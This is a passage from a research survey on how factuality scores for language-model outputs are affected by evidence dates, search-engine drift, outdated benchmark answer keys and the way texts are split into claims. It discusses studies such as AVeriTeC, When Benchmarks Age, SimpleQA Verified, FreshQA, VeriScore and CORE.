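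AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Some earlier datasets had paired claims with evidence published later, which a fact-checker could not have read at the time of the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore told annotators to use only documents published before the claim and gave them a search tool that filtered by date. They describe this protection as approximate. Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong, and when annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-checking article, which can be several days later.

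Lu and Setiawan measured how well the rule had worked. They recovered a trustworthy publication date for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 419 of those, or 18.8%, were later than the claim. For the other three fifths, they found either no date or only the date an archive saved the page. They also didn't check a sample of the recovered dates by hand, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

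They then gave a small open model, Qwen3-14B, up to five pieces of evidence for each of 2,513 claims and asked whether the claim was true. Its accuracy was 6.3 points higher with all the evidence available than with only the evidence they could date to before the claim. But they had no such earlier evidence for 1,361 of the claims, so the model received none in the restricted condition. On the other 1,152 claims, the gain was 3.1 points. This is still an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the date filter also removed some older pages that had no readable date.

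The gain was larger for true claims, of which the model recognised 10.4 percentage points more when it had all the evidence. If an evaluator's chance of confirming a true claim, $s$, rose by the same amount, the score of a text in which 80% of the claims are true would rise by about eight points. Lu and Setiawan found no such effect on QuanTemp++, another set of real claims, where only 4.1% of the evidence was later than the claim and accuracy changed by 0.05 points. The effect evidently depends on how much of the evidence returned by the search is later than the claim, so neither figure can be used as a general correction.

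The AVeriTeC rule is meant to test whether a checker could have reached the verdict at the time, so any later evidence gives an unfair advantage. A factuality score measures whether the text is right, so a 2026 page that gives the date of a 2024 election is good evidence, as long as the verifier applies it to the right date.

### What the verifier remembers

Limiting the evidence to a certain date doesn't limit what the verifier learned in training. In the Eastmere example, a verifier with a training cutoff of March 2025 may have learned that Adeyemi is mayor. If the search returns a vague passage from the January 2026 copy, the verifier may rely on its training and reject the claim about Calder. It may do the same with the January 2024 copy, even though the evaluator chose that copy to test what was true then.

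Lu and Setiawan tested for this kind of memory by giving Qwen3-14B 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first as written and then with placeholders for the names and dates. The share of true claims that it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. It labelled the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as true with certainty, but labelled the same sentence false with the placeholders. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because it answered "false" more often and most of the claims were false.

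Removing names makes any claim harder to judge, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training data predates 97.5% of the claims. GPT-2-XL accepted more of the true claims without the names, whereas Qwen had accepted fewer. This supports the explanation that Qwen had relied on memory. However, GPT-2-XL is much weaker than Qwen and differs in many other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of Qwen's drop came from memory.

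Few test claims are recent enough to rule out that a model read about the outcome in training. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a report on a competition for checking claims that include images, notes that only 22 of the test claims came after the January 2025 cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers required all evidence to be older than the claim, but that rule does not cover what a model learned in training.

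A verifier with an early training cutoff can score newer models too low if it relies on outdated facts from its training and rejects correct updates. A verifier with a late cutoff may misjudge claims when the evidence is old. Neither study measured how much this changes factuality scores. A simple safeguard is to test the verifier on pairs like those in VitaminC, using some facts that changed before its cutoff and some that changed after.

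### Several versions of the same page

Özer and Yıldız tested how well models answer questions about the past from different versions of a Wikipedia page. Their dataset, Temporal Wiki, contains questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. The "closest" version of the page dates from just after the year in the question, and the "latest" is the newest available. The "cumulative" version joins all the yearly copies up to the question's year, in case editors had deleted something. The models read either the whole page or the 12 short excerpts that best matched the question.

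The study reports accuracy separately for questions that each model could and couldn't answer without a page. Weighting the two groups by size gives these overall figures:

| Model | Excerpts, closest (%) | Excerpts, latest (%) | Excerpts, cumulative (%) | Whole page, closest (%) | Whole page, latest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87 | 85 | 84 | 76 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 71 | 73 | 76 | 68 |
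| Mistral 7B | 77 | 73 | 73 | 74 | 66 |

Using the latest page instead of the closest one lowered scores by two to seven points with excerpts and five to eight with whole pages. Adding all the earlier copies didn't help, perhaps because the extra text contained more outdated answers.

The method favours the closest snapshot, though. Özer and Yıldız discarded questions when that snapshot lacked the answer, but they didn't apply the same check to the latest one. They also removed tables and bulleted lists from every page, which is often where Wikipedia lists a player's former teams or a politician's terms of office. The latest snapshot might do better with complete pages.

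The dates attached to a page can also mislead a model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the revision date, when an editor changed the text, from the collection date, when someone downloaded it. An old revision downloaded today still contains old text. The researchers gave models excerpts from two revisions of a Wikipedia page, with the correct revision dates, and changed only the collection dates.

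One pair of revisions covered the ice hockey player Jordan Harris. The August 2024 revision listed his team as the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 revision listed it as the Boston Bruins. The question was which team he was on as of 16 July 2025. In one condition, the newer revision had a collection date of 16 July and the older one had 17 July. In the other, Oh and colleagues swapped the dates. The right answer was the Bruins in both conditions.

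Across 595 pages, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points when the older text had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%, and most of its new errors were answers from the older text. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. In a test on 128 pages, two commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed only small effects.

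This is an extreme case, because one collection date matched the question exactly and the other was a day off. Swapping dates far from the question had much smaller effects. Accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower when both texts had a real collection date than when neither had one, but the drop was statistically reliable in only three of the five models. The extra labels in the prompt may also have caused some of the drop. Evaluators should still keep the download date in their own records and show the verifier only the date of the text.

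Both studies measure question answering, so their figures don't convert directly into factuality scores. A model that answers a question has to choose among several teams in the text, while a verifier is given a claim that names one team and only has to decide whether the evidence supports it for the right date. Having the team's name makes the relevant passage easier to find, but the verifier may also approve an outdated claim because an old sentence matches it.

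### Search results that change

With live search, the evaluator doesn't choose the date of the evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated web searches after about three months for 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two older sets of short-answer questions, and compared the top three pages. It measured overlap as the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct pages across both lists, so lists that share two of their three pages score 0.5. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, and it fell to 0.30 and 0.24 when the order of the pages also counted.

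The verdicts changed much less than the pages. A small language model used the results to grade short answers and gave no verdict when it was too uncertain. At a setting that allowed up to 20% wrong verdicts, its error rate went from 16% to 15% on TriviaQA and stayed at 18% on HotpotQA. The share of answers it judged changed by at most two percentage points. New pages often contain the same facts as the old ones. But most of these questions concern settled facts and three months is a short time, so the result is less reassuring for claims about current office-holders.

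An evaluator might try to recreate an earlier search by limiting results to pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on nearly 400 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For each question, they searched for pages from before it opened and collected about 100. A language model then rated how much later information each page contained.

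| Result | Google (%) | DuckDuckGo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Questions with a page that gave major later information | 71.0 | 81.2 |
| Questions with a page that gave the answer | 41.0 | 54.8 |

The later information got through in several ways.

- *Updated pages.* The filter returned a missile database from 2017 for a question with a cutoff in 2021, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023.
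- *Links to newer articles.* An article from 2016 had nothing recent in its main text, but a box of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- *Wrong dates on the page.* One page gave 2020 as its last update and also stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Checking the date printed on the page would not have caught this.
- *Missing events.* A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

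Pages were more likely to contain information from after the cutoff when the cutoff was older. On Google, about 46% did for cutoffs in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025. Older pages have had more time to change, so the 2025 figure will probably rise.

The leaks made forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, a language model's average squared error was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.25. An evaluator that reads ten results instead of 100 would see fewer leaks, since even these questions had an average of only 2.6 pages that gave the answer. Forecasting questions also concern events that were undecided at the cutoff, whereas many claims in a biography concern settled facts.

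How much an updated page distorts a factuality score depends on the date for which the claim is checked. If an evaluator wants to know who was mayor in October 2024, an updated page that gives the dates of each term helps. A page that names only the current mayor can lead to a wrong verdict, and the date filter may still present it as a page from 2024.

Search companies also change or close the services that evaluators use. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would shut down the Bing Search APIs, which let other programs request search results, on 11 August. Existing users would lose access too, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025). Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) reported that Microsoft recommended a search function within its Azure AI Agents product instead, though large customers such as DuckDuckGo would apparently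 keep their access. Anyone who had built an evaluator on the old service had three months to replace it, and any difference between scores before and after the switch could come from the new search.

### A missing experiment

No published study appears to have scored the same long answers against several dated copies of one source while keeping the claims, search method and verifier the same. Amatya and colleagues came closest, but they changed the source from the web to Wikipedia. Their Wikipedia copy was from 2023 and their web results were newer, so the date may explain part of the 20-point gap. That part is probably small, because most facts in a biography don't change within three years.

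The experiment would be fairly easy to run because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages. Researchers could extract the claims from a set of biographies once and check them against copies from 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. They would also need to run the verifier twice on the same copy, because some of its verdicts would probably change even with the same evidence.

The results should show gains and losses separately. If 5% of claims gain support between two copies of the evidence source and 4% lose it, the score rises by only one point even though 9% of the verdicts have changed. Two models could also have the same small change in score for opposite reasons, one because newer articles confirm its recent facts and the other because it repeats errors that editors had not yet removed. Verdicts would probably change far more often for biographies of living politicians and athletes than for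 those of people who died long ago, so the choice of people would matter as much as the number of years between the copies.

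## Answer keys that go out of date

SelfAware, a 2023 set of test questions, includes a question about which country has the most people. Its answer key gives China, so a model that correctly answers "India" gets no credit. An answer key, like a dated copy of Wikipedia, fixes the evidence at one point in time, and the grader of a short-answer test usually has no other evidence.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how out of date five popular tests (TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware) had become. A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, whose factual answers can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, an automatic system looked for the current answer to each one, first in Wikipedia and then, if necessary, through up to 15 Google searches. Wikipedia supplied only 22.3% of the answers. Eight models released between July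 2023 and September 2024 answered the same questions, and a language model judged whether two answers stated the same fact.

### Three measures of an ageing key

There are $n$ time-sensitive questions. For question $i$, let $k_i$ be the answer in the key, $w_i$ the current answer and $a_i$ the model's answer. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The drift score is the share of answers in the key that are out of date:

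$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[k_i \neq w_i].$$

The misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the key counts it as wrong:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i = w_i \text{ and } a_i \neq k_i].$$

The alignment gap is the model's score by current facts minus its score by the key:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i = w_i] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i = k_i].$$

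Suppose a test has 100 time-sensitive questions and the key is out of date on 30 of them. A model answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. On the 30 with an outdated key, it gives the current answer 15 times, the old answer nine times and some other answer six times. It scores 42 + 9 = 51 against the key and 42 + 15 = 57 against current facts. The drift score is 30%, the misleading rate is 15% and the alignment gap is +6 points. The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because the model also gets credit for nine outdated answers when scored against the key.

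A second model with older training data might be right on 45 of the 70 questions whose answers have not changed. On the rest, it might give the current answer nine times and the old one 15 times. It would then score 60 by the key and 54 by current facts. The key would put it nine points ahead of the first model, when it should be three points behind.

Something similar happened with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. On its time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B matched BoolQ's answer key 70.0% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B matched it 59.1% of the time. Against current answers, Llama scored 57.6% and Qwen 63.8%. This doesn't prove that Llama remembered older facts, because a model that guesses "yes" or "no" will match either the old answer or the new one without knowing the subject.

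### How much of a test is affected

| Test | Released | Time-sensitive questions (%) | Drift score (%) | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2 | 37.1 | 9.2–19.9 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8 | 63.8 | 7.6–17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 9.5–24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6 | 36.9 | 8.1–23.1 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2 | 28.3 | 10.5–22.5 |

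The last two columns cover only the time-sensitive questions. A peer reviewer of the paper multiplied the drift scores by the time-sensitive shares and found that between 0.8% and 8.8% of each test was out of date. Jiang and colleagues replied that this understates the problem, because their measures describe errors among the time-sensitive questions. Both figures are legitimate, but readers need the reviewer's figure to interpret a score for the whole test.

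The effect on a full score is the alignment gap multiplied by the time-sensitive share. For GPT-4o-mini, the effect is 3.1 points on TruthfulQA, the largest for any model on any of the five tests, but only 0.2 points on TriviaQA.

The errors also affect some models more than others. GPT-4o-mini, Ministral and the two Qwen models had a positive gap on all five tests, which means the old keys lowered their scores. The four Llama models had a positive gap in only eight of 20 cases. Comparing a Llama model with one of the others on the old keys would therefore tend to favour the Llama model.

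### The 64% for BoolQ

BoolQ's drift score of 63.8% conflicts with other figures in the study. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, which includes 17.1% where that answer differed from the key and 60.7% where it matched. Since the key was current for that 60.7%, at most 39% of its answers can be outdated.

A more exact figure is possible because the questions have only two answers. If the key is out of date, a "yes" or "no" must match either the key or the current answer. The model gives the current one on a share $M$ of the questions and the old one on a share $M - G$, since questions with an up-to-date key add nothing to the gap. The drift score is the sum:

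$$D = M + (M - G) = 2M - G.$$

This gives between 26% and 30% for all eight models.

The BoolQ drift score of 63.78% is most likely a copying error, because the study reports the same figure as the share of BoolQ questions on which Qwen2.5 14B gave the current answer. The Natural Questions drift score, 24.19%, also matches the same model's share on that test, and it seems too low. GPT-4o-mini matched only the current answer on 24.1% of those questions and only the key on 11.0%, so the current answer and the key must differ on at least 35%. With both figures corrected, the drift scores run from about 26% to 37%, though the Natural Questions score may be higher, and the outdated share of the whole BoolQ test falls from 8.8% to about 4%.

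Errors in the search also make the real rates of outdated answers uncertain. Human checkers judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers accurate. A wrong retrieved answer usually makes the key look outdated. If a tenth of the retrieved answers were wrong and none of the wrong ones matched the key, a test with 20% outdated answers would appear to have about 28%. The search can also miss an outdated answer if it returns an old page that agrees with the key. In a check of 150 questions, the step that picked out the time-sensitive ones missed none but wrongly included 15.

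The eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested were small and are now old, and none was a reasoning model. The larger of the two Qwen models, with 14 billion parameters, matched both the current facts and the old key more often than the smaller one, but its alignment gap was wider on four of the five tests. Today's models are far stronger and have newer training data, so they would probably lose more points to these keys than those eight did.

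### Why an old passage brings back the old answer

Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The passage is as old as the answer key, and models generally rely on text in the prompt over what they learned in training. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the passages, seven of the eight models moved towards the old answers.

| Model | Alignment gap without the passage | Alignment gap with the passage |
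|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.67 | −12.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.44 | −14.89 |
| Ministral 8B | +4.89 | −15.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | −7.78 | −7.56 |

By the formula for yes/no questions, Qwen2.5 7B went from 14 current and 12 old answers per 100 questions to about seven current and 19 old ones. Its score against the answer key can still rise, so a reader who sees only that score would think the passage had helped.

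BoolQ was created to test reading comprehension, and for that purpose an answer that matches an old passage is correct even if the facts have since changed. Outdated answers become a problem when researchers use the result to measure factuality.

One example suggests that some keys were wrong from the start. The question is whether people have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British streaming service, and the key's answer is "yes". But the passage describes ITV Hub+, a paid version without adverts, which implies that the ordinary version was free. The drift score can't distinguish an expired answer from one that was never right, because in both cases the key differs from the current answer.

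### Outdated answers and invented ones

An answer key that lists only the current mayor marks both outdated and invented answers as wrong. A model that names last year's mayor needs newer information, while one that names somebody who never held the office has probably invented the answer.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, the study with the probe that estimates whether a fact has changed, separates these errors by using dated records from Wikidata. It covers 3,511 queries about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners. These are answers by Llama 2 7B, with a training cutoff of September 2022:

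| Type of wrong answer | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder at the training cutoff | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| A holder who had left before the cutoff, on a fact that has changed since | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| A former holder, on a fact that hasn't changed since the cutoff | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
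| Nobody in the records | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

Only the Pennsylvania answer is a direct result of the model's training cutoff. Tuchel had already left Paris and Sharp owned Dynabook by then.

The study scores how well each probe separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe for changed facts scored 0.80 to 0.93 across six models, while methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56. A model's confidence is therefore almost useless for telling whether its answer is out of date. A second probe, which distinguished names of former holders from names that matched nobody on record, scored 0.89 to 0.99.

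Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models. An unmatched name may also be real, since Wikidata may lack a coach or list them under a different spelling. It would be simpler for test designers to keep former answers in the key, with dates. A grader could then report outdated answers separately from the rest.

### Questions with stable answers

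The easiest way to keep an answer key from going out of date is to ask only about things that don't change. SimpleQA's annotators could ask who Meredith's partner is in Season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*, but not who her partner is in the show as a whole. Wei and colleagues did not let them add "as of 2023" to a question, because this would have made the test somewhat contrived. ChatGPT flagged questions whose answers might change, and a second annotator had to confirm that each answer would stay the same.

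*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later group of tests, has a short-answer part with a similar rule. It accepts questions about facts that don't change and questions that contain a date, such as who was US president in 1995. Every answer must be supported by Wikipedia.

Even a question about the past can gain a second right answer. One faulty SimpleQA item was about the year the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce. The exhibition showed the car in 2014 and again in 2015, so an answer key written after the first showing would have been correct for only a year.

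The main drawback of such a test is that it doesn't measure whether a model knows current facts. A model could do very well on SimpleQA and still name the wrong person as the current prime minister. This limitation is acceptable for research on what models have memorised, and Amatya and colleagues were still using SimpleQA questions in 2026.

### Corrected keys

SimpleQA Verified keeps questions whose answers are stable and corrects the answer key. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and then checked the remaining answers against several sources. They dropped 101 questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers and 44 where the sources gave numbers that differed from the key by more than 5%.

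These 145 questions were 12% of the 1,218 left at that stage, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated for the original set. The two figures use different standards, but the way the questions were selected probably also raised the rate. At several earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models can all miss a question because its answer key is wrong.

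The original grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the key gave 8,282, but the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Counts up to 50 still have to be exact.

The average score hardly changed, because the repairs made the test easier and the choice of hard questions made it harder. Individual models' scores did change. Claude Opus 4 was 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on the original test and five points behind on the new one. This shift came partly from how the hard questions were chosen, not only from the better answer key. The three models used to choose them included an earlier Claude and GPT-4o, and the models whose scores fell significantly were GPT-4o and the newer Claude models.

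The corrections date from September 2025, and the design includes no way to update them. Models with search get nearly everything right, so the test is useful only for models answering without it.

### Refreshed keys

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions designed to account for changing facts. A quarter of the questions have answers that almost never change, a quarter have answers that change over several years, and a quarter have answers that change within a year or less. The rest contain a false premise that the model has to point out. Each question has a date for its next review, and the researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

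A question can also move between groups. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but its premise would become true if he married again.

A model can still match an updated answer key by luck. *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama when the researchers wrote the paper, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could give the right answer from outdated knowledge.

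The answer key needs continual updating. According to the project's page, FreshLLMs, it will be updated weekly or on request. A copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists 54 versions between 26 February 2024 and 6 May 2025, with a gap of almost seven weeks around the new year. Anyone who uses the test in 2026 should first check the date of the newest key.

Updating answer keys automatically would be cheap, but a person would still have to check the answers. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 to look up current answers to 798 questions from Natural Questions, about six cents each. At the accuracy they measured, around 84 of those answers would be wrong.

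Updating the answer key also makes scores from different weeks hard to compare. If a model's score drops from March to June, either the model or the key may have changed. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues advise testing on the latest version as soon as possible after its release. Because the project keeps the old versions, researchers can also grade a saved answer against the key from the week the model wrote it.

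### New claims every quarter

VeriTaS (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the questions as well as the answers. It tests how well systems check claims rather than how accurately they write, so it is most relevant to the verifiers used in factuality scores. It contains claims that professional fact-checkers have already investigated, many of which include images or videos. There are 1,000 claims for each quarter from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2026, and the researchers have promised to keep adding more until at least the end of 2028.

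Four language models read each fact-checker's article and rate the claim from −1 to +1. Using three categories, human annotators agreed with the resulting verdict on 97.5% of 204 claims. Fact-checkers mostly publish on false or misleading claims, so language models also write corrected versions of some. These versions make up about half of the set.

Tests use new claims because models may have read the verdicts on old ones in training. Without search, the models' average squared error rose from roughly 0.6 for claims from before their training cutoffs to more than 0.8 for later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. A verifier that scores well on old claims may therefore do much worse on recent news.

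Memorised verdicts aren't the only possible cause of the drop, since a model also knows less about recent events. The size of the drop can depend on how the questions are worded, too. *Test of Time* (2026) found that a simple rewrite by a language model could remove the drop from an existing test, although the models stayed the same. The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that a test hasn't leaked.

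Rothermel and colleagues consider only the newest quarter's claims generally suitable for reliable testing, so nobody can follow progress on a fixed set of claims. Each quarter costs about $660 in fees for commercial models, plus computing time for an open one. The larger risk is that claims will run short. The number of published fact-checks has been falling since early 2025, and the project would stall if the fact-checkers or the shared format for their verdicts disappeared.

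### Searching in place of a key

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) grades answers without an answer key. A language model writes a search query from the question, summarises up to three results and notes what is still missing. It uses that note to write the next query, and after three rounds it decides whether the answer is correct. One verdict takes about 27 seconds and costs less than half a cent.

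The researchers compared the verdicts with those of three human raters, using a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in these tests:

| Search engine and rounds | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Serper (Google results), one round | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Serper (Google results), three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |
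| Brave, three rounds | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Tavily, three rounds | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Searching clearly helps, but on AmbigQA the choice of search engine changes the agreement with human raters by 0.21. The raters could see the tests' reference answers and marked a response as true if it agreed with the reference. AmbigQA dates from 2020 and HotpotQA from 2018. Where a reference answer was out of date, SAGE would disagree with the raters when it found the current answer, so these figures don't show how well it handles outdated keys.

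SAGE also has no way to discount unreliable sources when several of them repeat the same error, and it still needs a reference time. One of the paper's examples asks where EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is being held "this year". In 2025 the system found the right answer, Suzhou in China. When Badshah and colleagues presented the paper in July 2026, they had to add a footnote saying that the conference had moved to Hungary. A saved answer of "Suzhou" would now be wrong unless the evaluator had also saved the date of the question.

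### The mayor of Eastmere under each design

In the invented town of Eastmere, Calder lost the mayor's office to Adeyemi in May 2024 and regained it a year later. This example shows how differently these designs treat one changing fact.

| Design | What the test would ask or check | Effect of the two elections |
|---|---|---|
| Stable questions | Who won the mayoral election of May 2023? | None, the answer is always Calder |
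| Corrected key | The same question, after a check against several sources | None |
| Refreshed key | Who is the mayor now? | Someone changes the key twice |
| New claims | A recent claim about the mayor, if a fact-checker has covered one | Each new quarter brings different claims |
| Search | Who is the mayor now? | The verdict depends on the day of the search |

For models that answer from memory, stable questions with a corrected key are the best choice, because a difference between two scores can't come from a change in the world. For an assistant with search, those questions are too easy and don't test whether it can find current information. A refreshed key suits it better, provided that each answer has a start date and, once it expires, an end date. A grader could then mark the same saved reply as of any day and would never have to discard an old answer.

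## Which claims are counted

A short-answer test fixes in advance what a model has to get right. To score a long answer, an extractor first has to turn the text into a list of claims, and the same text can be divided into claims in many different ways.

The invented biography of Isla Pennock ends with "She won the Kinnear Medal in 1912 and died in Perth." The encyclopedia article confirms everything but the year, which it gives as 1921.

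| Number of claims | The list | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| One | The whole sentence | 0% |
| Two | Pennock won the Kinnear Medal in 1912. Pennock died in Perth. | 50% |
| Four | Pennock won a medal. The medal was the Kinnear Medal. Pennock won it in 1912. Pennock died in Perth. | 75% |

Each list accurately represents the sentence, so even a perfect verifier would produce all three scores. Splitting the sentence into more claims can also lower the score. If Pennock had never won a medal, the list of two claims would still give 50%, but the list of four would give 25%, because three of its claims depend on the award.

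### How finely to split

*ElementCheck* compared several evaluators on 380 answers averaging 465 words. SAFE checked 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34 and VeriFastScore 28. ElementCheck's own evaluator, which starts from whole sentences, checked 17.5.

People don't always agree with an automatic splitter. When Min and colleagues had experts revise the claims InstructGPT extracted, the experts split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. By the experts' standards, InstructGPT split too finely more often than too coarsely. FActScore's automatic version uses InstructGPT's claims without these corrections.

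Splitting a text into very small claims can also mean that one statement is counted several times. From a text about Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world, although the last claim contains all the others.

Coarse splitting has the opposite problem, because one wrong detail makes the whole claim count as wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives partial credit instead. Its extractor splits "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core statement about the population and two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The verifier checks the parts together and marks the ones that are wrong, so if only the year is wrong, the model loses one unit out of three.

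On 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 points, depending on the verifier, and VeriScore's by 8.7 to 9.0. TriQua was closer by less than a point with every verifier. Part of that advantage may come from using the human scores as the standard, since they were based on finely split claims, which favours a method that counts small units.

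### Opinions, advice and other uncheckable text

If Pennock's biography also said that her field guide was a joy to read, an encyclopedia could not be used to confirm or refute that opinion. An evaluator that extracts every statement and uses only two labels would count it as unsupported. The full biography would then have six supported claims out of nine instead of six out of eight, and its score would fall from 75% to 67%.

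Of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues examined, five were subjective, such as a journalist's praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman that PerplexityAI had copied from Wikipedia. If a sixth of all its unsupported claims were subjective, leaving them out of the count would raise PerplexityAI's score by about 1.5 points.

VeriScore skips such content, and the number of remaining claims depends heavily on the type of text. Song and colleagues found 2.08 claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in answers to prompts shared by ChatGPT users, and 0.03 in fictional stories.

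Three raters compared the claims that SAFE and VeriScore had extracted from 120 texts. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and 19 of those preferences were marginal. They objected to SAFE claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number".

The comparison favoured VeriScore in two ways. Song and colleagues asked raters for the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce. They also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, although it might have removed some of the claims the raters disliked. The result is good evidence that VeriScore's filter works as intended, but it doesn't show that its scores are more accurate.

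The filter also lets through some text that makes no claim. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore had extracted bare song titles, such as "One Moment More", from a response about the singer Mindy Smith and labelled them as supported claims.

### Pronouns and missing context

Splitting a response into claims can remove the information needed to check them. For example, "She wrote for the school's newspaper" doesn't identify the person or the school. An extractor can restore such details, but the verifier may then be checking a different claim.

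*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) measured how restoring context to claims affects factuality scores, using biographies by 12 language models. Only splitting the text into claims gave an average score of 33%. Then rewriting each claim to restore its context raised the average to 46% without changing the number of claims. In a closely related comparison, restoring context changed 19% of the verdicts, mostly from unsupported to supported. About half of the changes to supported involved replacing a pronoun.

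The verifier was a small model based on Llama 7B, and it handled pronouns poorly even though its instructions named the subject of the biography. A stronger verifier would probably gain less from the rewriting.

A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The verifier rejected the true claim that Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family, but accepted a longer version that also wrongly called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, his brother-in-law. Added context can also make the verifier reject a true claim. It accepted "He began his wrestling career" for the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but rejected the claim after the rewriting gave him another wrestler's real name.

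Wanner and colleagues therefore give the verifier both versions and ask it to judge only the short one, using the longer one as background. This method handled the wrestler example correctly. Its average scores ranged from 41.5% to 61.5% across four ways of preparing the claims. Because these claims have no human labels, nobody can tell which score is most accurate.

Newer extractors can produce claims that need much less repair. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 automatically extracted claims by hand. Only one misstated the original answer, and another 13 (3.2%) were impossible to understand without the surrounding text.

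Even when each claim is clear on its own, checking claims separately can miss an error in the answer as a whole. If a model merges the careers of two people with the same name, each claim may be supported by one person's Wikipedia page or the other's. To catch such errors, *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) groups the claims that the text presents as being about one person. Annotators then link each group to a single Wikipedia page and check every claim in it against that page.

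### Repeated and obvious claims

A model can raise its precision by repeating safe statements. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. It wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. FActScore can count each paraphrase as another supported claim.

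Their remedy, Core, selects claims before the verifier sees them. Each claim $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Core chooses the set with the largest total weight:

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if claim } i \text{ implies claim } j \text{ or the reverse.}$$

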